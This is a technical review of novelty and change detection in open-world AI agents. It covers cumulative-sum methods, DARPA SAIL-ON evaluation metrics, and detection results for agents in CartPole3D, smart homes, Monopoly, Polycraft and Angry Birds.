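Developers can rarely collect examples of everything an agent will meet, but an agent has an advantage over an image classifier because a permanent change in its world keeps affecting what it observes. Weak signs of the change can therefore add up until they are convincing. However, every new observation is also another chance of a false alarm.

### Evidence and errors over time

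If a detector raises a false alarm in 2% of normal episodes (an episode is one game or task) and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 episodes is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. To keep that chance to 5%, the false alarm rate must be about 0.1% per episode. Each SAIL-ON trial was a series of episodes with a novelty introduced at an undisclosed point, and one early report was enough to spoil the trial. Goel and colleagues ran their pogo stick agent through three series of 50 normal episodes. A version that also monitored other characters' behavior raised false alarms in three of the 150 episodes, which spoiled two of the three series.

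Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, originally for quality control in factories. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe two early rules. Shewhart's rule raises an alarm as soon as a single reading falls outside set limits. Page's rule, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), also uses earlier readings. If readings have density $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it, the evidence for a change from one reading $x$ is

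$$e(x) = \log f_1(x) - \log f_0(x)$$

The rule adds up this evidence, resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Before the change, the evidence is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterward, it is positive on average, so the sum climbs.

In one of their examples, readings are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the mean shifts from 0 to 0.5. Each reading $x$ adds $0.5x - 0.125$ to the sum. This amount averages −0.125 before the shift and +0.125 after it. The table gives approximate delays for this example.

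| Average readings before a false alarm | Delay with single readings | Delay with a cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 210 readings | 30 readings |
| 10,000 | 1,560 readings | 50 readings |

Making false alarms ten times rarer multiplies the first delay by more than seven but adds only about 20 readings to the second. In general, if $\gamma$ is the average time to a false alarm, the shortest achievable delay is roughly $(\log \gamma)/I$ when $\gamma$ is large. Here $I$ is the average evidence per reading after the change, which equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $f_1$ and $f_0$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

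An agent facing an unknown novelty doesn't know $f_1$, so it has to accumulate some novelty score instead. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that a detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still be quite likely to raise one early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm at once in half of all trials, and after 2,000 episodes in the other half, averages about 1,000 episodes but spoils half the trials. The alternative is to limit the probability of any false alarm, but according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), this often means detecting the change later.

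### The Weibull agent for CartPole3D

Boult and colleagues built an agent that accumulates evidence in CartPole3D, where balls fly around the cart and can knock the pole over. The agent receives positions and velocities, not images. It chooses each push by simulating the next step or two, which also gives it predictions to check. These are slightly wrong even in the normal world, because the agent cannot copy the exact state of the world into its simulator. Detection works as follows:

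1. Measure 64 quantities. Of these, 34 describe where objects start, 9 describe how fast they move, and 21 are errors in the agent's predictions.
2. Collect these quantities from the first 40 steps of 3,000 normal runs, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each.
3. In a new episode, use the fitted curves to convert each quantity into a probability that it is abnormal, and add up the probabilities at each step.
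4. Compare the distribution of these sums with the distribution from normal episodes, using KL divergence.
5. Convert the divergence into a probability that the world has changed, and accumulate this over episodes.

Step 4 treats both sets of sums as normally distributed. With means $\mu_t$ and $\mu_n$ and standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_n$ for the test and normal episodes, the divergence is

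$$\ln\frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t - \mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the sums in normal episodes have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A test episode with the same standard deviation has a divergence of 0.125 if its mean is 0.15, and 2 if its mean is 0.3.

Step 5 is needed because single episodes were too noisy. A ball that hits the cart can produce values unlike any in the training data, but the next episode will probably be normal. A lasting change, however, raises the divergence repeatedly. In very unstable worlds, many episodes end before the agent has collected 40 steps, so Boult and colleagues also raise the probability of novelty after consecutive failures, an addition they describe as ad hoc.

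In a blind test, evaluators introduced four types of novelty at three levels of difficulty, with 30 trials of 200 episodes for each combination. The agent raised no false alarms. In the table, performance "held up" if it stayed within two standard deviations of normal.

| Type of novelty | Trials detected | Average delay | Trials in which performance held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (the balls themselves differ) | 100% | 3.8 episodes | 93% |
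| Actions (the balls move differently, for example by attacking the cart) | 100% | 8.6 episodes | 46% |
| Relations | 3% | Too few detections | 99% |
| Interactions | 1% | Too few detections | 98% |

For action novelties, the delay fell from 15 episodes at the easiest level to 4 at the hardest, where the agent kept the pole up for only a third of the time.

Boult and colleagues also tested a version that used normal distributions instead of Weibull curves. At first it raised a false alarm in every trial. They then made it ignore any value within three standard deviations of the mean, but false alarms still occurred in 28% of trials with agent novelties and 23% with action novelties. Part of the difficulty is that chance deviations accumulate. The 21 prediction errors alone produce 840 values in 40 steps, and about two of these would fall outside three standard deviations by chance even if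 the data were normal. The real data were not normal, and some quantities had much thicker tails.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the normal version was more sensitive as well as less reliable. It detected the novelty in every trial that it did not spoil with a false alarm. It took 2.7 episodes for agents and 4.9 for actions, fewer than the Weibull version in both cases. A stricter threshold might have removed many of its false alarms while delaying detection somewhat, so a fair test would compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate.

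### What "nearly 100%" leaves out

Boult and colleagues report that their agent detected nearly 100% of the non-nuisance novelties in the blind test, but it detected 51% of novelties across all four types. The first figure excludes the relation and interaction novelties, which they classified as nuisances because the agent balanced the pole about as well after them as before.

By that standard, most of the agent novelties were harmless too, since performance held up in 93% of those trials. Yet detecting them counts as a success, so the headline figure includes detections of harmless changes but excludes failures to detect them. Applying the criterion to individual trials would still give a high detection rate, but most of the evidence would come from the action novelties, the only type that often hurt performance.

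The agent's design also contributed to the misses. Its developers had expected "interactions" to mean contact between the balls and the cart. They now suspect that the evaluators had changed how the balls interact with one another, which the agent could not detect because it pooled the data from all the balls. Boult and colleagues conclude that it can be useful to monitor things that seem irrelevant to the task. This is sensible advice, but each extra measurement also adds a source of false alarms.

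### Surprise in a smart home

A detector can also monitor one overall measure of how improbable the data are. Holder, Eaves and colleagues took this approach in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* with OTACON, a SAIL-ON system that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognize what a home's inhabitant is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each episode is one day.

OTACON first learns a probability model $\hat{A}$ of normal sensor data, including how the features vary together. It then computes the surprisal of each new observation $x$:

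$$s = -\log p(x \mid \hat{A})$$

An observation with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. A high value alone does not raise an alarm, because unusual things happen in normal homes. A second component, the change-point detector, looks for a lasting change in the distribution of surprisal. It also estimates when the change began, so OTACON can discard data from before then and retrain on the rest.

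Holder and colleagues ran 90 trials of 200 days for each of eight novelties, which began between day 30 and day 50. A trial counts as a correct detection if OTACON reported the novelty only after it began. The delays are averages over those trials.

| Novelty | Correctly detected | Delay in days | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 17% | 103 | 0% |
| Habits change to those of one to ten months later | 94% | 14 | 3% |
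| Data from another inhabitant are mixed in | 90% | 7 | 2% |
| Sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 95 | 1% |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 1 | 9% |
| Cold sets off motion sensors at random | 57% | 37 | 11% |
| The inhabitant repeatedly pretends to leave | 87% | 19 | 0% |
| Daily activities speed up | 22% | 48 | 0% |

The three novelties that OTACON usually missed did little harm to its recognition of activities, but Holder and colleagues still count them as misses. The average detection rate is 59% over all eight novelties and 84% without these three. A dead bedroom sensor may matter to someone relying on the home to monitor an elderly person's health, even if the software can still infer from the time of day that the person is asleep.

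False-alarm rates varied from 0% to 11%, possibly because of differences between the homes. The four novelties tested in one home had rates of at most 1%, while the highest rates came from two other homes. The kind of novelty is unlikely to explain the variation, because false alarms by definition came before the novelty. A threshold that works in one home may therefore be too sensitive in another.

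Two standard methods for detecting drift in data did much worse overall. One looks for a rise in the classifier's errors. These varied so much from day to day that, even after tuning, the method raised false alarms in 76% to 100% of trials. The other tests each feature separately for a change in its distribution. With so many features, at least one nearly always crossed the threshold early. Holder and colleagues made this method usable by tightening the test and requiring 60% of the features to change, but false alarms still ranged from 9% to 88%. It beat OTACON on the cold-weather novelty, with 90% of trials correctly detected, probably because the cold affected motion sensors throughout the home, changing many features at once.

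### Comparing predictions with what happens

Surprisal in OTACON depends on what the sensors report, but an agent that acts can also ask whether its actions had the expected results. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will follow each action. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* uses one called DreamerV2, which represents the current state of the world as a probability distribution. The detector obtains four versions of this distribution: one from the history of the episode and the current image together, one from the history alone, one from the image alone, and one from neither. Let $D_h$, $D_x$ and $D_0$ be the KL divergences between the first version and each of the other three, in that order. The detector reports novelty when

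$$D_h > D_0 - D_x$$

In a familiar world, the history predicts the state well, so $D_h$ is small. A guess made with no information is much worse than one made from the image, so the right side is large. With invented values, $D_h$ might be 1 and the right side 20 − 3 = 17. After a novelty, the history becomes misleading and the image may be harder to interpret. If $D_h$ rises to 15 and the right side falls to 20 − 8 = 12, the detector reports novelty.

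The rule has no threshold to tune, so developers do not have to guess how large a future novelty will be. But they also cannot make the detector less sensitive where false alarms would cause serious problems.

In tests on simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, the false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every normal environment. The paper does not specify whether this is a share of steps or of episodes. If the rate were 1% per step, an episode of 200 independent steps would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. An older method, which runs a CUSUM on each feature's prediction error, had average false-alarm rates of 31% on Atari and 28% on the robots.

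How well the world-model detector worked depended heavily on what changed. When the cars in the Atari game Freeway became invisible, the detector responded almost instantly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. In a one-armed version of Boxing, it took 53 steps on average to respond, and its AUROC was 0.71. For a four-legged robot with altered damping, its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The detector worked from images, where a change in damping may be hard to see.

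Prediction errors can also accumulate. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applies a CUSUM to the prediction error of a later model, DreamerV3. An agent that is still learning makes errors that drift over time, so a fixed idea of normal error would cause false alarms. Yang therefore compares each error with the average of recent ones. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest error exceeds that average, the sum is

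$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 8. An error that jumps by three standard deviations adds 2.5 each time, so the alarm comes at the fourth reading. With one reading every 100 frames, that takes about 400 frames. When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later, with no earlier false alarm in three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and all three started from the same trained agent. The moving average also has a cost, because it can absorb slow changes such as gradual wear in a motor.

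An agent can sometimes detect a change without a world model. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) compute only the average of each window of recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong existing detectors, with roughly 600 times less computation. They argue that windows also reveal patterns across several steps that prediction-error methods miss.

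Monitoring an agent's confidence in its actions may miss a change, because the agent may keep acting confidently after its world model's predictions have started to fail. In the experiments with DreamerV2, the uncertainty of the agent's choices was only weakly related to the world model's surprise. This casts doubt on the assumption in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) that a robot will be unsure how to act wherever its world model predicts badly, since both learned from the same data.

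### Changes that only action reveals

A world model learns from what the agent does, so it has little information about places the agent had no reason to visit. In one of the grid worlds, an agent learned to go through a door from left to right and never needed to look back at it. When the agent saw the back of the door in a later test, the detector reported novelty, although that view had also been possible during training. The evaluators wanted it to report a disabled goal instead, and its accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91%.

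The opposite problem is a real change that stays hidden because the agent never does anything to expose it. Goel and colleagues' agent acts in Polycraft, a Minecraft-like world where a rival competes for the materials to make a pogo stick and other characters trade. A neural network in the agent learned from normal games how each kind of character behaves, and it flags actions to which it assigns a very low probability. When a novelty changed how familiar characters behaved, this network alone correctly detected the change in 65% of trials and raised false alarms in 3%.

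In one novelty, the rival becomes willing to trade. The network detected this change quickly when the rival also started acting like a trader, but never detected it when the rival behaved as usual and traded only if the agent approached it.

Waiting longer would not have helped. As long as the agent leaves the rival alone, its observations have the same distribution as before, so the evidence per reading, $I$ in the formula for delay, is zero. To detect the change, the agent has to try trading with the rival, which has shown no interest. Each action lowers the agent's score, and countless other experiments would reveal nothing.

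An agent's experiments can also cause false detections. Goel and colleagues suspect that their agent's exploration changes the world in ways that alter how other characters behave. The network may then classify that behavior as novel, which prompts the agent to explore even more.

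## How often the SAIL-ON agents detected novelty

In DARPA's SAIL-ON program, different people built the agents and designed the tests. Holder and colleagues point out that in earlier research the same people often did both, so they could have prepared their agents for the supposedly unexpected changes.

### Trials with a hidden change

The program selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, and kept the evaluators' novelties secret from the builders. The evaluation teams created novelties for two perception tasks, recognizing images and recognizing human activities, and for five games: Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and ViZDoom, which is based on the shooting game Doom. Musliner and colleagues, the OpenMIND team, say that the builders received only a very small set of example novelties. Each of the three major evaluations included more types of novelty and more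 domains than the last. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types in the program's novelty hierarchy, in three domains and a separate military one.

In each trial, a series of games, the novelty arrives at an undisclosed point and lasts until the end. The agent can learn during a trial but starts the next one afresh. Three measures describe detection:

- The *correctly detected trial (CDT) rate* is the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty after its introduction and not before.
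- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty before there is any. It counts trials, not games.
- The *delay* is the number of games that pass after the change without a report, averaged over correctly detected trials only.

Suppose a trial has 50 games of Monopoly, and the evaluators double all rents from game 16 onward. The table shows how four possible first reports would score.

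| First report of novelty | Correctly detected? | False alarm? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 16 | Yes | No | 0 games |
| Game 19 | Yes | No | 3 games |
| Game 9 | No | Yes | Not counted |
| Never | No | No | Not counted |

An agent that reports novelty in game 9 gets no credit, even if it reports again in game 16. A trial with neither a correct detection nor a false alarm counts as a miss, so the shares of trials with correct detections, false alarms and misses add up to 100%.

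The delay excludes missed novelties, so it can make an agent look better than it is. An agent that immediately detects half of the novelties and misses the rest has an average delay of 0 games, while one that also detects the rest, but ten games late, has an average delay of 5.

### Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent from Arizona State and Tufts universities that led on most measures in an early SAIL-ON evaluation. The agent played 100 games in each trial against three standard opponents.

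The agent's detector stores expected values, such as rents, mortgage rates and the odds of each dice roll, and reports novelty when the game departs from them. The agent can read some of these values directly from the state of the game but must infer others from the results of actions, such as selling a property. The table gives the CDT rate for each type of novelty and level of difficulty, with the best competitor's figure in parentheses.

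| Novelty | Example | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Rents or mortgage rates change | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Class | There is a new kind of property or action | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Representation | Properties change position or color set | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

The agent did best when the novelty changed a value it was already tracking. It had no stored value to compare with a new kind of property or action, which probably explains the lower rates for class novelties. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, so some failures may have been early alarms rather than misses.

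The evaluators' difficulty ratings predicted detection poorly. The agent detected hard class novelties slightly more often than easy ones, but percentages such as 3.33% and 90.32% suggest only about 30 trials for each combination, so this gap could easily be due to chance. Holder and colleagues also conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

A later agent from the same two universities, described by Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, could detect changes in what players can do. It predicts the state of the board and compares the prediction with the actual state. It also reports novelty if a player takes an unknown action, if an action fails although all its preconditions hold, or if an action succeeds although a precondition does not. For example, a novelty might require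 players to build on every property of a color in the same move, or lose the new buildings at the end of that move. An agent that built a single house would expect it to remain on the board, but the house would be gone. Thai and colleagues report high detection rates in a third-party evaluation.

Coltrane, an agent from Charles River Analytics, also checks expectations but treats them as probabilities. It keeps a small number of hypotheses about each part of the game and detects novelty when statistical tests show that none of them explains the data (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2022, *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*). A single roll of 8 rules out an ordinary die, but a loaded die takes longer to detect. If the loaded die lands on 1 a quarter of the time and on each other number 15% of the time, it takes about 300 rolls on average for the evidence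 to favor it over a fair die by 1,000 to 1.

Loyall and colleagues made detection harder by letting Coltrane observe only events during play. For example, it could discover a new property only when a player landed on it. They report that performance typically recovered within a fraction of a game, so detection must have been fast in those cases. This does not show how often Coltrane detected novelty. A later paper, *Coltrane*, describes the goal as recognizing changes that affect the agent's task. An agent designed for that goal could have a low CDT rate because it ignores harmless changes, which are also counted in the measure.

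### Polycraft

Goel and colleagues report the most detailed results, for their pogo stick agent in Polycraft. They tested it on 288 novelties in three trials each, for a total of 864 trials, and ran three more trials without any novelty. Each trial had 50 games, and the novelty appeared after the first 5 to 20 games.

The basic version of the agent checks its expectations by logical reasoning. It predicts the effect of each action and detects novelty if the result differs, if an action fails, or if it can find no plan for a goal that should be achievable. Goel and colleagues also tested versions with two additions, the behavior network that monitors other characters and a learner that replaces actions that no longer work by trial and error. A vision-only version reports only the novelties that an image-based detector finds. In the table, the share of misses is what remains after subtracting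 correct detections and false alarms.

| Version | CDT rate | False-alarm rate | Missed | Delay in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3% | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0.69 |
| With behavior network | 86.1% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| With learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 13.0% | 0.76 |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 0.39 |
| Vision only | 56.6% | 34.1% | 9.3% | 3.44 |

The behavior network checks expectations about how characters behave, though it resembles a density score in that it flags improbable actions. Only the vision-only version relies on a standard OOD method. It compresses and reconstructs each image and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty.

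The comparison is weak evidence of which method is better, because the versions used different information. According to *NovelCraft* (2022), the game provides both an image and a text description with the names and positions of objects at every step. (Goel and colleagues used the NovelCraft image dataset to train the vision-only detector.) The basic version can therefore recognize a new type of object by its name, while in an image the same object may be distant or partly hidden.

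The vision-only version's main weakness was false alarms. In trials without one, it detected the novelty 86% of the time, the same as the basic version. It scores each game by the highest reconstruction error of any small square patch in the game's images, which helps explain the false alarms. An image has room for 64 patches, and a successful plan has about 60 actions. With one image per action, that makes about 3,800 patches, and a single odd-looking patch of normal scenery can cause a false alarm.

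A separate test of the image detector found that its alarms were less reliable on hidden novelties than on known ones. Goel and colleagues used novelties they knew about to set a threshold at which 95% of alarms would be genuine. On novelties that an outside team had designed, only 85% were. The detector caught 85% of the games with a novelty but flagged 30% of the normal ones. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, they would spoil nearly every trial. The 34% in the full evaluation therefore implies that the agent used a stricter setting or that its false alarms clustered in certain trials.

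### Which novelties the Polycraft agent missed

Goel and colleagues sorted the Polycraft novelties into ten types. The table compares the basic version with the version that had both additions.

| Type | Example | CDT rate, basic | CDT rate, with both | Delay, basic | Delay, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Traders appear in different areas | 96% | 96% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Objects | Fences block access to trees | 96% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
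| Actors | A thief steals the agent's items | 92% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environments | Wind alters the agent's movement | 92% | 93% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attributes | A new kind of tree yields no rubber | 87% | 91% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Representations | Item names are partly scrambled | 85% | 85% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Events | Trees rot and regrow | 77% | 78% | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Goals | A rival seeks different resources | 70% | 99% | 3.21 | 0.21 |
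| Interactions | Traders are sometimes busy | 64% | 66% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Actions | The rival trades instead of the traders | 61% | 78% | 3.76 | 1.93 |

Both versions detected nearly all new objects and characters, which appear in the text description under unfamiliar names.

Interaction novelties had a low CDT rate but almost no delay, so the agent nearly always detected them either at once or not at all. We would expect this pattern if detection depends on a particular encounter. In the example, the agent must approach a trader at the wrong moment to learn that traders can be busy. Goel and colleagues attribute some misses to the agent always prioritizing crafting the pogo stick over looking for novelties.

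The basic version was also weak on goal and action novelties because it had no model of how other characters normally behave. In one case, the rival mined diamonds first. The basic version missed this, but its performance suffered little because its own plan happened to mine diamonds early. The behavior network identified the rival's early mining as improbable. Adding the network helped less with action novelties, some of which have no visible effect until the agent interacts with the affected character.

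Goel and colleagues do not explain the results for event novelties. One likely reason is that the agent perceives only the room it is in, so it may miss a tree that rots elsewhere.

Each version went through the evaluation only once, so small differences between them mean little. The version with both the behavior network and the learner had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, against 6.1% for the version with only the behavior network. The learner starts only after other attempts to deal with a failure, so it is unlikely to have prevented false alarms in normal games, and the difference more probably reflects variation between runs.

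### HYDRA and Angry Birds

HYDRA, an agent developed largely at the Palo Alto Research Center, combines an OOD method with checks of expectations. It simulates its plan and compares the predicted states with what happens. In the first version, which Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) describe in *Model-Based Adaptation to Novelty in Open-World AI*, HYDRA detects novelty when the largest difference between the two exceeds a threshold. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) uses a weighted average instead:

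$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma^i \lVert s_i - \hat{s}_i \rVert$$

Here $s_i$ is the observed state at step $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted state, and $n$ is the number of steps. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because small errors accumulate over time.

In CartPole, this check was the only detector, and HYDRA responded to a detection by trying to repair its model of the game. It attempted no repairs when the experimenters raised gravity from 9.8 to 20, and attempted a repair in 30% of trials when they raised it to 40. SAIL-ON would have counted most of these trials as misses, although HYDRA still balanced the pole about as well as before. HYDRA responded faster in Polycraft, where it corrected its model after one game when breaking a tree produced two, three or five times as many logs as usual.

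HYDRA has three detectors for Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds. One is a simple OOD method, an object classifier that flags anything it cannot assign to a known class with a probability of at least 0.65. It reached 100% accuracy on six types of level with new objects, but it misclassified a new orange bird as a known red one.

The second detector checks the plan. It adds 50 points for each pig whose survival differs from the prediction, plus the error in the bird's maximum height. Its threshold is 10, so one pig that unexpectedly survives is enough to exceed it.

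The third detector uses a neural network to predict the reward from each shot and takes the prediction error as a novelty score. The table shows how well this score separated shots in changed levels from shots in normal ones.

| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gravity no longer affects the birds | 0.909 |
| A butterfly gives nearby pigs extra health | 0.865 |
| A magician turns objects into pigs | 0.855 |
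| A radioactive area kills the birds | 0.764 |
| The blue bird splits into five | 0.546 |
| There is a new styrofoam block | 0.536 |
| There is a new orange bird | 0.536 |
| A new object teleports the birds | 0.530 |
| A storm pushes the birds | 0.528 |

The score was little better than guessing for five of the nine changes, including all three that introduced a new object or bird. Using several detectors partly compensates, because the object classifier can recognize a new block that barely affects the reward. But the classifier, too, failed to detect the orange bird.

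HYDRA reports an unknown object immediately, but the plan or reward detector must exceed its threshold in more than three consecutive games before HYDRA reports novelty. This rule reduces false alarms but delays those reports by at least three games. The AUROC figures are for individual shots, so they cannot be converted into CDT rates. They also come from published novelties, not hidden ones.

*NovPhy* has 40 novelty scenarios in the same kind of game. It did not measure whether its seven learning agents detected novelty, because the experimenters told the agents when it appeared. Its human results provide a standard for performance on the task.

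Holder and colleagues' summary of SAIL-ON does not give detection rates for image or activity recognition, but it explains how these tasks differ from games. An agent in a game can look for information and gets feedback when it acts, while an image-recognition system has to request feedback, for example by asking for the correct labels of some novel images.

### How false alarms can raise the score

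The OpenMIND team found a flaw in judging detectors by their CDT rate. Their Science Birds agent included a "semi-random" detector that caused false alarms. Removing it lowered the false-alarm rate, as intended, but also lowered the CDT rate. Musliner and colleagues concluded that false alarms raise the CDT rate when most trials contain a novelty.

To see why, consider trials with 12 normal games followed by 38 with a novelty, close to the average in Polycraft. An agent that detects 40% of novelties at once, misses the rest and never raises a false alarm has a CDT rate of 40%. Now suppose it also raises an alarm at random in 1% of games. The chance of no random alarm in the 12 normal games is $0.99^{12}$, or 0.886. The chance of at least one in the next 38 games is 0.317, and any such alarm counts as a correct detection if the agent would otherwise have missed the novelty. The new CDT rate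 is

$$0.886 \times (0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.317) = 0.523$$

The random alarms raise the CDT rate from 40% to 52%, although the agent is no better at recognizing novelty and now spoils 11% of trials. They raise the rate only for weak detectors. If the agent already detected 85% of novelties, the same alarms would lower its CDT rate to 80%.

More trials without novelty would reduce the incentive. If half of all trials had no novelty, and the agent got credit for raising no alarm in them, the random alarms would lower the first agent's overall score from 70% to 56%. In the Polycraft evaluation, only 3 of 867 trials had no novelty.

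An agent that ignored its observations and raised an alarm at random in 3.7% of games would have a CDT rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 36%. The vision-only detector's results, 57% and 34%, are not much better. But the detector was not just guessing, because it took an average of 3.4 games to report a novelty, while random alarms at that rate would take about 14.

An agent could reach a CDT rate of 100% in the Polycraft trials by always reporting novelty in game 21, because every novelty had arrived by then. Its only false alarms would be in the three normal trials, but its average delay would be 7.5 games. The versions of the Tufts agent that used logical reasoning had average delays of less than one game, so their high CDT rates cannot come from a strategy like this or from random alarms.

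### Gaps in the public record

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider the secrecy essential for building agents that can handle open worlds. Their overview does not fully review the results, and there appears to be no public table of detection rates for all ten teams. The available figures may be higher than was typical, since teams with good results have more reason to publish. In the Monopoly evaluation, even the best competitor's CDT rate was at most 24% in seven of the nine combinations of type and difficulty.

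The Polycraft results are also weaker evidence about hidden novelties than they may seem. In Goel and colleagues' evaluation, the agent builders knew 216 of the 288 novelties during development, and the published tables combine these with the 72 hidden ones. The highest overall CDT rate, 88.7%, could therefore come from detecting 95% of the known novelties and only 70% of the hidden ones.

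## Whether detecting novelty helps an agent adapt

For an agent with a task to complete, noticing a change is useful mainly if it leads to better performance. *NovPhy* gives this as the reason evaluations of open-world agents usually put more weight on adaptation than detection.

After a change, an agent may notice that something is different, characterize the difference, revise its model or plan, and succeed at its task. Suppose birch trees appear in Polycraft, a Minecraft-like game, and give no rubber, unlike the familiar oaks. The agent notices the change when it fails to collect rubber from a birch. It characterizes the change if it works out that birches are the problem, and it revises its plan if it goes to an oak instead. It succeeds if it then crafts the pogo stick. An agent can complete any of the first three steps and still fail at the next. It can also succeed without noticing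 the change, for example if it happens to pick an oak.

Holder and colleagues concluded from SAIL-ON that agents' performance after a novelty did not directly depend on accurate detection. They also reported that the agents' ability to characterize novelties did not significantly help them adapt. The published results of individual agents allow a partial test of the first conclusion.

### Winning without noticing

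The Monopoly agent of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues won 76% of its games before any novelty was introduced. The table shows its detection rate and its win rate after a novelty for four of the nine combinations of novelty type and difficulty.

| Novelty | Trials correctly detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% |
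| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% |

The agent did better under hard representation novelties than in the normal game, even though it failed to detect most of them correctly. Under hard class novelties, it won little more than 25% of games, the share each player would win if all four were equally good. The best competitor won 43% of games under hard class novelties, although no competitor detected more than 24% of them. Over all nine combinations, the correlation between detection rate and win rate is only about 0.17.

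This is partly because some novelties do no harm. Representation novelties in Monopoly mostly rearrange the board. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who describe the simulator used in these tests in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, consider such changes less relevant to an agent that reads a symbolic description of the game than to one that relies on images. They also show that the effect of a change can depend on a small detail. Boardwalk and Park Place normally form a color set, and a player must own both before building on either. If both turn lime green, an agent that cannot adapt can play on as before. But if only Boardwalk changes color, each property becomes its own set, and a player who notices can build on one without buying the other.

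The agent's design also helped. It looks only one move ahead and scores the result by estimating future rents, so it has no long-term plan that a novelty could disrupt. Its scoring formula contains few fixed constants and takes most of its inputs from properties of the game that can change, such as rents and the size of color sets. Holder and colleagues call an agent "robust" if it withstands a novelty without adapting to it. They found that this happened when an agent's approach did not depend on the details that changed.

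SAIL-ON's main measure of adaptation, novelty reaction performance, does not distinguish robustness from adaptation. It is

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{\text{agent's performance after the novelty}}{\text{baseline agent's performance before it}}$$

where the baseline is a strong agent with no means of handling novelty. If the baseline wins 50% of normal games, an agent that wins 76% both before and after a harmless novelty scores 1.52 without having adapted to anything.

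Other agents cannot adapt until they detect something. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that stops learning once its initial training ends. When it detects a novelty, it updates its model of the rules and retrains on imaginary games between moves. It detected 74% of the novelties in a SAIL-ON evaluation with no false alarms, and its win rate did not always drop when it missed one. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues made many properties extremely expensive or rent-free. Win rates fell from about 48% to 25%, and retraining restored them to about 50%. An agent that retrains only after detecting a novelty would have had to detect this one to recover, but the experiment did not test this because retraining went ahead whether or not the agent had detected anything.

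### Better detection, no better results

The Monopoly figures come from different novelties, so they cannot show whether the agent would have won more often if it had detected novelty more often. The Polycraft evaluation gives better evidence because Goel and colleagues ran several versions of their agent on the same novelties. One version added only a detector, the network that flags unusual behavior by other characters. The table shows how often each version correctly detected the novelty and how often it crafted the pogo stick.

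| Type of novelty | Detected, basic | Detected, with network | Crafted, basic | Crafted, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 70% | 96% | 81% | 83% |
| Actions | 61% | 74% | 94% | 95% |
| Environments | 92% | 96% | 41% | 41% |
| Relations | 96% | 91% | 48% | 47% |
| All ten types | 83% | 86% | 64% | 64% |

The network greatly improved the detection of goal and action novelties, but the agent was already coping well with those, so its performance had little room to improve. Environment and relation novelties hurt performance far more. The basic version detected nearly all of them but still failed more than half the time because it could not determine what to do next.

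In the birch tree example, the basic agent noticed when it failed to collect rubber from a birch, and it tried to repair the failed action. To keep the search manageable, it tested variations only of actions that involve a single object, but collecting rubber involves both a tree and a tree tap. So it never tried the same action on an oak, and it eventually gave up. A version with a trial-and-error learner solved the problem without having to work out that birches give no rubber. It broke every birch in the area, which left the planner only oaks to choose from.

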